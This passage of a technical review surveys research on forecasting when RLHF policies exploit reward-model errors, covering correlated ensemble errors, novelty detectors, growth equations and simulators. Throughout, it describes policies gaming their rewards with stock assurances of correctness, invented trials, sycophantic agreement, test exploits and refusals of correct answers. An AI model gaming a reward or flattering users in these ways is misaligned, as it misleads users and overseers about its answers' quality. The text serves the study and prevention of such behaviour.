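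The same work used such an audit to compute a guaranteed limit on how much best-of-N could lose. The method uses anchors to estimate the variance of the average score's error, adds a margin for sampling error, and computes the limit from the result. With 80 pairs of solutions, the margin was 0.61, far larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017. In all 855 combinations of settings, the limit was no lower than the largest loss the scale allowed. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs. A developer with that many verified answers could learn a lot about the reward models' errors by examining the answers directly.

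This evidence comes from a preprint, and the policies in these two audits had at most 500 million parameters. The test sets contained 120 and 200 prompts, with no human evaluation. The algebra doesn't depend on the size of the experiments, but an effective size of 1.5 may not hold for larger reward models or for the responses of a policy trained against them.

### Models from different companies

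Larger models from different companies also make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven companies to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine models are equivalent to only 2.2 models with independent errors, and adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6.

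Agreement among all nine models was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been unrelated. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, to an average of 0.39 from about 0.44 for models from the same company. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company lowered the ensemble's effective size to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items.

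Judging logical relations between sentences is very different from scoring answers about herbal tea, and annotators often disagree about those relations. Kohli therefore repeated the test on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The effective size was 2.0. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. The test used language models asked to pick the better response, not reward models trained on preferences, so the exact figures may not carry over to reward models.

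Groups of human annotators had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8. This suggests that people's errors are less alike, but the comparison favours people. Kohli simulated each group by drawing ten labels from a pool of annotators and used the same pool's majority label as the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied a much larger set of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 language models answering the same multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another set of questions, usually with ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 chose the same wrong option in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

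Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also agreed more often if both were accurate, even after accounting for company and architecture. This may be because better models are converging on similar representations of the world. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain some of the effect, because accurate models will tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

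Kim and colleagues then used individual models to grade the others' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The policy is usually a language model much like the ones behind the reward models, so its most common false beliefs may be ones the whole ensemble shares. In that case, the starting policy already produces the overrated answers, and training only has to make them more frequent.

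### Policies that exploit a mixed panel

Correlated errors on a fixed test don't prove that a policy will learn to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tests this directly with a 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K. For each solution, an evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with stock assertions that the answer had to be right, and some repeated the final answer over and over.

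Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with the average of four from different model families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. One of the four was still the policy itself, so the ensemble wasn't fully independent, but the other three stayed fixed throughout.

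Including the true answer for some prompts in the evaluator's instructions worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed high when 10% of prompts had true answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The policy mostly didn't exploit the evaluator on the other 99%, perhaps because it couldn't tell which prompts had true answers, so a habit of empty reassurance lowered its reward on some of them. This result comes from mathematics, where true answers are easy to obtain. Supplying them for 1% of prompts might also do less against an exploit that appears only on a narrow topic.

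A shared error can also make a policy stop giving good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer that a language-model judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judges were strict and accepted only about a third of the untrained policy's answers. They often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia.

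The judges came from four laboratories but made largely the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges therefore offered little protection against these mistakes. After training against the vote, one policy refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had previously named correctly, and the other refused to name 95%. A forecaster would have seen the near-unanimous rejection as reliable evidence that the answers were wrong.

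### Where shared errors come from and how far diversity helps

Some shared errors come from the annotators. In the Reddit preference data of *Helping or Herding?*, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the post. Every member of the ensemble learned both preferences from these labels, and training amplified them well beyond anything in the data. If annotators were similarly fooled by invented trials, training members with new seeds would not help, because each would learn from the same mistaken choices. Only different labels could correct the error, such as labels from annotators with enough time to check sources.

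Lists need another explanation, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, at about 8%. The researchers suggest that the ensemble members extrapolate in similar ways. Members with different seeds may score responses differently near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they can all confidently continue the same trend. Even the members with different pretraining seeds had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same web text and on the same preference pairs, all of which could lead them to extrapolate in the same direction.

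A more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem with the news summaries, because the fault lies in what the developers chose to measure. A summary with fewer claims and no figures has fewer chances to contradict the article, so a perfectly accurate judge of consistency would also favour it. Ensembles improved results only slightly on this task, and using different pretraining seeds hardly mattered.

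Diversity improves an ensemble more than size does when it reduces the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation of 0.39 would raise the effective size of nine models from 2.2 to 3.5. By the same formula, doubling the number of models to 18 would raise it only to about 2.4. But models from different companies don't reliably have less correlated errors, so a developer has to measure the correlation against an anchor, preferably on responses like those the policy will write.

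Ensemble members can share a serious exploit even when the correlation between their errors is low, because the correlation averages over all responses and an exploit may be rare before training. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented trial, that all five members overrate these answers by 3 points relative to the others, and that their remaining errors are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between two members' errors is then 0.08, and the effective size of the ensemble is 3.8 out of 5. If an invented trial actually makes an answer 1 point worse, the ensemble's average score is still 2 points higher for answers that contain one. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.25, the share of answers with an invented trial rises from 1% to 97%.

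A forecaster who sends only disputed responses to an anchor would probably miss this exploit, because the members disagree no more about answers with invented trials than about other answers. The forecaster should also send the anchor some responses that every member scores highly. In this example, answers with invented trials score 2 points above the rest on average, so they would make up far more than 1% of the highest-scoring answers. A person who looked up the trials in a few dozen of those answers would very likely find the error.

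## Uncertainty and novelty measured on a single reward model

An ensemble requires several reward models, and disagreement between them can't reveal the errors they share. Other methods look for signs of error using only one reward model. Some estimate how uncertain a score is, while others measure how much a response differs from ordinary responses, on the assumption that reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. None of these methods requires a measure of the response's true quality.

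### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A distributional reward model returns a distribution of scores instead of a single number, usually as an average μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of responses A and B are independent and normally distributed, then

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits both numbers to the annotators' choices. Suppose B's average is 1 point higher. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives B a 92% chance of winning, but if both are 2 it gives only 64%. The model can therefore account for split votes by widening the spread as well as by narrowing the gap.

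The spread mostly reflects how much annotators disagreed about similar responses. If nearly all of them chose the answer with the invented trial, training doesn't teach the model to give such answers a wide spread. For responses unlike any in the training pairs, the model extrapolates both the score and the spread, so the spread may be narrow despite the lack of evidence.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

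Measuring a lack of evidence takes a different calculation. Suppose the reward model's head is linear, so that a response with features h has the score θ·h. If the two responses in a training pair often differed in how detailed they were, the data constrain the weight on detail tightly. If they rarely differed in spacing, the weight on spacing could take many values. The matrix

S = sum over training pairs of (h_w − h_l)(h_w − h_l)ᵀ

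records how often the pairs differed in each direction, with h_w for the preferred response and h_l for the rejected one. A standard result in RLHF theory limits how far the true weights can lie from the fitted weights θ̂, with a constant B setting the size of the allowed region. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that the lowest score consistent with this limit is

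θ̂·h − √B × √(hᵀ S⁻¹ h).

The last square root measures the uncertainty. If 400 pairs differ by one unit of detail and four by one unit of spacing, the uncertainty is 1/√400 = 0.05 for a unit of detail and 1/√4 = 0.5 for a unit of spacing. To compare two responses to the same prompt, a forecaster would replace h with the difference between their features.

S depends on which responses the annotators compared, but not on which ones they chose, so the calculation can show where data are scarce but not where they are wrong. If an invented trial had fooled the annotators in all 400 pairs, the uncertainty about detail would still be 0.05.

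### Distance in activation space

A similar calculation works with a reference set of ordinary responses in place of the training pairs. The forecaster runs each reference response through the reward model, records a vector s of activations, and computes the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

A shift of the same size adds more to this distance in directions where the reference responses vary less. Suppose one activation tracks detail and has a standard deviation of 2, while another tracks broken grammar and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a mean of zero, and they are uncorrelated.

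| Answer about the herbal tea | Detail | Broken grammar | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an invented trial | 3 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Garbled | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

For the invented trial, the distance D is √(3²/4 + 0.2²/0.25) = 1.6. If the reference activations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per activation. With two activations, the chance that an ordinary response lies at least as far out is exp(−D²/2), which is 30% for the invented trial and 0.03% for the garbled answer. A test that flags responses with a chance below 1% would catch only the garbled answer.

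Miao and colleagues apply this test to InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training penalises information in those numbers that doesn't help predict the annotators' choices. An earlier paper, *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had linked overoptimisation to outliers among these compressed representations. The later paper uses the starting policy's responses as the reference set and tracks the share of the trained policy's responses that the test flags.

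The experiments covered four policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits generally lay much further out than the others. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and stopping when it rose gave a better policy than training to the end. Adding a distance penalty to the reward also helped where exploitation had been common. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16%, with ties in the rest. On ordinary requests for help, it preferred them in 28% and 24% of comparisons, respectively.

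However, Miao and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for only three faults: severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. One of their examples is an answer about soil for cacti that also explains how to move a succulent outdoors. An answer with an invented trial has none of these faults, so GPT-4 would have labelled it normal. Although the normal responses stayed close to the starting policy's, many of them could therefore contain invented trials.

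The 1% threshold isn't a measured false-alarm rate either. Miao and colleagues remove outlying reference responses before the test and transform the representations so that exploits stand out more. Both steps could change how many good responses the test flags. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require counting how many responses the test flags among those a reliable judge has found to be good.

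The method may also depend on InfoRM's compression, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations did not reliably correspond to exploits. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it isn't conclusive. If the finding holds, a forecaster with an ordinary reward model would have to train a separate InfoRM model on preference data and look for outliers in that model instead. Miao and colleagues did this to monitor policies trained against other reward models.

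Their choice of reference set raises another problem. They argue that distance from the starting policy's responses is equivalent to last-layer uncertainty, but the proof assumes that the preference data came from the starting policy and that the two responses in a pair are independent. In their experiments, the preference data came from existing public datasets, and the two responses in a pair share at least a prompt. A response could be unusual for the starting policy but common in the reward model's training data. The reverse could also happen, and then the score would be unreliable even though the distance was small.

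### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures novelty with a second network. It adapts curiosity, a technique that rewards a reinforcement-learning agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly. Its method, caution, subtracts the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it.

The prediction target T(x, y) is the reward model's activations after its first ten layers, which stay fixed. A smaller network P learns to reproduce these activations on ordinary responses. Its error on a new response,

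‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

should be small for text like its training examples and larger for unfamiliar text. Best-of-N then selects the response with the best combination of a high reward score and a low error.

Yu and colleagues trained P on up to 5,000 examples, with questions from the GSM8K training set and answers sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. They tested it on other GSM8K questions, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They used a small reward model based on DeBERTa. The table gives the share of selected answers that were correct.

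| Test questions | Reward score alone, at the best N | Reward score alone, N = 512 | Score and familiarity, N = 512 | Familiarity alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At N = 512, caution raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues highlight a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score.

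Some of this gain probably comes from formatting. One printed example required the final answer after four hash signs, and the reward model often gave high scores to long solutions without them. Familiar responses usually included them, and Yu and colleagues say that caution filters out badly formatted answers. Many questions in BIG-Bench Hard are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is worse than guessing and suggests that many selected responses had no readable final answer. Caution may therefore be better at detecting a missing answer marker than at detecting bad reasoning in a familiar format.

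At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% for caution, in which P predicts the reward model's activations, and 74.9% when P learned to predict the output of a random network instead. Larger versions of P had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%). Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor is also accurate on the activations for unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

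### Support in the reward model's training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines familiarity by the reward model's training data. The network has one head that returns the score and another that predicts the next token in the training responses. A token is supported if its predicted probability, given the text before it, is above zero, and a response is supported only if all its tokens are. Because language models give every token some probability, the cutoff in practice has to be a small positive number instead of zero.

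This definition makes long responses more likely to fail. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 200-token response fails 18% of the time and a 700-token response fails 50% of the time, whatever their quality.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores supported responses more accurately than unsupported ones. They paired each response that a policy produced during RLHF with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the reward model and a gold model gave the higher score to the same response. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

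If half the responses are unsupported and the forecaster flags all of them, these figures imply that it would catch roughly 63% of the reward model's mistakes, but would also flag roughly 43% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly. Flagging half the pairs at random would give 50% for both. The mistakes also include good responses that the reward model scored too low, which are not exploits.

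Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Unsupported responses were more common later in training, after the policy had been learning to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Late responses could therefore have more scoring errors even if they were just as familiar as early ones. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would help separate the two explanations.

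Dai and colleagues keep the policy in the supported region by changing the estimates of future reward that guide training. They assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and calculate the values of supported tokens as usual. In theory, training then converges on the policy with the highest reward among those that use only supported tokens. This reward still comes from the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't rule out exploits made of familiar text. For example, "A trial of 312 patients found a clear drop" contains only ordinary words in an ordinary order, and annotators may have seen many such sentences.

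### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean exploitable

A reward model can score an unfamiliar response accurately. If the starting policy always answers the tea question in paragraphs, a table of real trial results would be unfamiliar, but the reward model might be right to score it highly. Training is supposed to produce better answers than the starting policy usually gives, so some departure from that policy is a sign of success. A forecaster who treated every unfamiliar high-scoring response as an exploit would misclassify these improvements.

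The opposite mistake, failing to flag a familiar response that the reward model overrates, is more serious. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the reward model and the gold model disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses. Several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. Length and confident tone vary widely in ordinary text, so a policy can use more of either without writing anything unusual.

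Distance is especially insensitive to a change in one attribute when there are many activations. With 128 activations, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary response averages 128, and a test set to flag 1% of ordinary responses flags those above about 168. Suppose training makes every response longer, shifting its activations by three standard deviations in one direction. The average squared distance rises by only 9, and the share of flagged responses rises from 1% to about 4%. Flagging half of the responses would take a shift of more than six standard deviations. These figures assume normally distributed activations without the extra processing in Miao and colleagues' test.

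Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, caution selects better responses than ordinary best-of-N and comes close to the best available response as N grows. The proof assumes that the reward model weights every familiar feature exactly right and makes mistakes only on unfamiliar ones. The proof therefore doesn't apply if detail is a familiar feature that the reward model overrates. An auditor that learns from examples of exploits, such as the one that uses a reward model's activations, doesn't rely on this assumption, but it requires those examples.

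### From responses at hand to a forecast

All of these signals require an existing response. The rising share of outliers that Miao and colleagues observed came from a policy in training, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop but not to predict the exploit beforehand. To use the signals before training, a forecaster needs candidate responses from an adversarial search or the starting policy.

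Random samples from the starting policy are of little use when that policy also supplies the reference set, because a test calibrated to flag 1% of the reference set will flag about 1% of them whether or not the reward model has exploitable errors. As with disagreement, best-of-N samples are more informative. Using them, Yu and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy fell by nearly 8 points without any training of the policy. A forecaster could compare the novelty of the highest-scoring answers with that of average answers to the same prompts. If the highest-scoring answers are much more unusual, optimisation is probably pushing the policy towards text on which the scores are less reliable. If both groups are equally familiar, the highest-scoring answers could still be overrated, so somebody has to check their content.

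A forecaster who uses last-layer uncertainty still needs candidate responses. The forecaster can use the matrix S to compute which directions in feature space the training pairs constrained least, without any new responses. But the forecaster must then find text that moves the features in those directions, and there may be no readable text that does.

An unfamiliar response is also more likely to have a wrong score, but the policy is usually less likely to produce it. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, answers with an invented trial scored 1 point above the others and rose from 1% to 36% of the policy's output. Garbled answers that scored 2 points above normal but started at one in 10 million would reach about 0.02%. With β = 0.1, the invented-trial answers would reach 82% and the garbled ones 18%. A forecaster who ranked the two by novelty, or by how much the reward model overrates them,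 would wrongly put the garbled answers first in both cases.

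## When a scoring error becomes a policy's habit

Whether a policy turns a scoring error into a habit depends partly on how often the starting policy already writes the overrated kind of response, and partly on how the training run goes. A forecaster can't determine either from the reward model alone.

### The condition for a behaviour to grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for optimisation to make a behaviour more common. They start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by

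w(x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses to prompt x, so w averages 1 over the same responses. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour, such as citing an invented trial, and 0 for all others. With E for an average over the starting policy's responses, the optimised policy shows the behaviour in a share E[g·w] of its responses. Therefore

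change in share = E[g·w] − E[g] = E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w] = Cov(g, w).

The behaviour grows exactly when it covaries with exponentiated reward among the responses that the starting policy writes.

Now let p be the behaviour's starting share, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among responses that show it, and m₀ the average among the rest. The covariance becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

which amounts to multiplying the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. The reward model supplies the scores, but the starting policy determines p and also decides which responses enter the two averages. If p is 0, the behaviour stays at 0 whatever the scores are.

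### One scoring error, two starting policies

Suppose an invented trial adds 1 point to an answer's score and β = 0.2. Then m₁/m₀ is exp(5), or about 148. If 2% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented trial, the odds of an answer containing one rise from 0.020 to 3.03, and 75% of the optimised policy's answers contain one. If one in a million of the starting policy's answers contains an invented trial, the share after optimisation is only 0.015%. At that starting frequency, an invented trial would have to add about 2.8 points to appear in half of the optimised policy's answers.

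Best-of-64 shows a similar contrast. A batch of 64 answers includes at least one invented trial 73% of the time if 2% of the policy's answers contain one, and 0.0064% of the time if one in a million do. To be selected, that answer must also score higher than the other 63. If scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 1 point, both with and without an invented trial, the winning answer contains one only about 13% of the time at the 2% frequency. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the same variation cancels out of m₁/m₀, and the share of answers with an invented trial stays at 75%.

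A forecaster who knows only a behaviour's average effect on the score can wrongly predict whether optimisation will make it more or less common. Suppose 90% of the answers with an invented trial score 0.5 points below the other answers, because the trial sounds implausible, while the remaining 10% score 1 point above them. On average, an invented trial lowers the score by 0.35 points. With weak optimisation (β = 2), the odds of an invented trial fall by 13%. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.2), the odds rise about 15-fold, so a share that started at 2% grows to 23%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap gives the right direction when optimisation is weak enough. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring examples of the behaviour can outweigh all the others.

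They also tested the average gap on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The gaps were measured on answers from a different language model than the one used for best-of-N, so their direction carried over from one policy to another. But this is a weak test, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and to select the answers.

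The policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the starting policy, although the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The formula allows for this because a prompt counts for more when its gap is large or when the starting policy is about equally likely to agree or correct, which makes p(1 − p) high. Shapira and colleagues report the PPO result only for all prompts together, so their results don't test this explanation.

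### Habits that spread without a scoring error

A behaviour can covary with reward without causing it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For one training update, let w be each response's new probability divided by its old one. If the trait is a fixed property of the text, then

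change in the trait's average = Cov(w, trait).

This is the same algebra as before, but it holds for any update, whether or not training ever reaches the optimum.

Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Auditing this reward would reveal no error. Following the suggestion correlated with being right on the training prompts, and the policy learned to follow it.

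A habit of citing trials could spread in the same way. If most training questions concern treatments with well-known trials, an accurate reward for citing them could teach the policy to cite a trial whenever someone asks about a treatment. The policy would then invent trials when asked about a treatment such as herbal tea, for which it has no real trial to recall.

The Price equation doesn't forecast any of this, because computing w requires the updated policy. Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely matched the measured growth in sycophancy, but this shows that the equation correctly accounts for a change after it has happened. A forecaster still has to predict w.

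### Predicting growth from the first scored responses

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that predicts when a scoring error will become a policy's habit. The company used the rule while training Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, on a mixture of exact checks, rubrics and a reward model calibrated to human preferences. It trained Beam with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

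Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of responses and its rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the alternatives. The group average is then πg above the alternatives, so the behaviour has an average advantage of g(1 − π) and the alternatives have −gπ. Reflection AI assumes that each batch changes the log-weight of a behaviour by

κη × frequency × average advantage,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. The behaviour gains κη·gπ(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount, so the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

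dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π).

A behaviour becomes more common if its g is positive, becomes less common if its g is negative, and stays at its starting frequency if its g is near zero. Before training, the developers measure π and g on a few dozen groups of scored responses. They fit κη once, on one completed run.

The factor π(1 − π) slows the growth of rare behaviours, because few batches contain them. If g is constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% of responses takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and a behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. If the log-odds rose at a constant rate instead, these ratios would be about 2 and 3.

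Reflection AI tested a version of the rule for rewards, in which a reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for forecasts based on the best reward among several samples. The company also reports that the rule predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and that its staff used such predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting and template-heavy answers. The evidence on misbehaviour is weaker, because the company gives neither the number of misbehaviours tested nor the share of correct forecasts, and neither can be inferred from the correlation of 0.79.

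Several problems in the same project show what the rule may miss. Under an early recipe for conversational training, performance peaked and then collapsed when the policy exploited the reward model. In training on factual questions, the policy exploited a judge that inferred confidence from an answer's wording, and the developers had to replace the reward. Training on tasks that required clarifying questions led the policy to ask needless ones in ordinary conversation. Reflection AI doesn't report whether the rule predicted any of these problems. The needless questions would have been especially hard to predict, because the equation models how a behaviour changes under the reward it receives and leaves out habits that spread from other tasks.

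The measurements can also go out of date. Human raters gave most weight to coverage when they compared early checkpoints, and more to focus when they compared later ones. A kind of answer that deserved its score at the start could therefore be overrated by the end. In another case, the developers rewrote the reasoning in their demonstrations more concisely. The new starting policy scored the same as the old one in the company's conversational evaluation, but it improved much faster under an identical recipe.

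### How rare an exploit can be

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how starting frequency affects learning speed. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The table gives the number of training steps before half of the stories contained that word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
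|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency above zero is safe, and that rare exploits just take longer to become common.

Rarity delayed these words much less than Reflection AI's equation implies. With g held constant, "midnight" should have taken about 4 times as long as "forgotten", and "copper" about 20 times as long. The actual ratios were 1.6 and 4.1. One possible reason is that g varied. If the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, a bonus that very few responses receive amounts to many standard deviations for those responses.

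The lowest frequencies are also uncertain, because they match only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If Prime Intellect did count one "Tuesday" in 640 stories, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words could be different. Prime Intellect's keyword is an easy case, because a program detects it perfectly and rewards it every time.

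A policy may learn a rare exploit too slowly for it to become a habit before training ends, so a forecast depends on the length of the run. In one experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the only reward came from a language-model judge, and the researchers had not seeded the policy with exploits. Only five of the policy's 76,800 responses during training belonged to any of the families of exploit under study. No family met the threshold for counting as exploited, which was a rise of at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's conclusion, since a longer run might have ended differently.

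### Competition from the intended task

Prime Intellect also kept "silver" as the secret word and changed how it scored the visible task. The prompts set writing constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences. The total reward was a weighted sum of the constraint score and the bonus for the word.

The word "silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps when a response had to meet every constraint to score at all and the visible score stayed near zero. It took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted and the visible score was perfect from the start. It took 58 steps when the score was the average over all the constraints, and 77 when it was the average over seven of them. In those last two settings, the policy could still improve at the visible task.

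Reflection AI's equation suggests why. If responses differ a lot in how well they do the intended task, rewards vary more, so a fixed bonus equals fewer standard deviations. If they all fail or all succeed, the bonus accounts for most of the spread. Measuring a bias in points is therefore not enough without also measuring the spread of scores on the training prompts.

The same mechanism can make a fix worsen the problem. Prime Intellect added a constraint against the letter "v", which rules out the word "silver". The constraint also made the visible task harder, progress on that task stalled, and the policy used "silver" more than before.

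Training on easier tasks can slow exploitation and also lower its final level. In the programming experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), policies trained on easier problems exploited the tests less often, and doubling training from 400 to 800 steps made no significant difference. But Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

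True quality may rise or fall as an exploit spreads, so forecasting the spread isn't enough to predict the effect on quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the responses that an automatic checker accepts into correct answers and exploits. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses at first and 70% after training. If the exploits' share of accepted responses grows from 10% to 20%, the share of all responses that are correct still rises, from 54% to 56%. If the exploits' share grows to 30% instead, the correct share falls to 49%, even though the reward is the same.

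### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues make their forecasts by simulating the recipe. For each training prompt, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, exploits the tests, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes from these probabilities for the prompts that the recipe schedules, then raises or lowers the probabilities according to the rewards. It also adjusts the probabilities for prompts outside the batch, because an exploit learned on one problem tends to spread to others. Deng and colleagues set the strength of these effects using real training runs.

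Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs covering 33 recipes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They gave the simulator the larger model's answers from before training, with 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, but no data from that model's training.

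The simulator's 11.3% error in median onset is an average over the eight recipes, whose individual errors ranged from 0% to 19%. The recipe with 0% error also had 0% error when real runs were used as the forecast. This is probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs of that recipe reached onset, and Deng and colleagues record the last step for any run that doesn't. Leaving that recipe out raises the average error to 12.9%. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for a forecast from five real runs of each recipe.

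The strongest evidence comes from using the forecasts to choose the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues designed several new orders, simulated them, and picked four that looked safe. In real training, exploitation took hold 96.6% later on average under these four than under four standard orders. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in all, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute once a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes.

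Prime Intellect found a closer link between starting frequency and onset than Deng and colleagues did, probably because it changed only the rewarded word and kept the policy and task fixed. Starting frequency seems to predict the order in which exploits take hold when little else differs, but it seems much less reliable across policies and training recipes.

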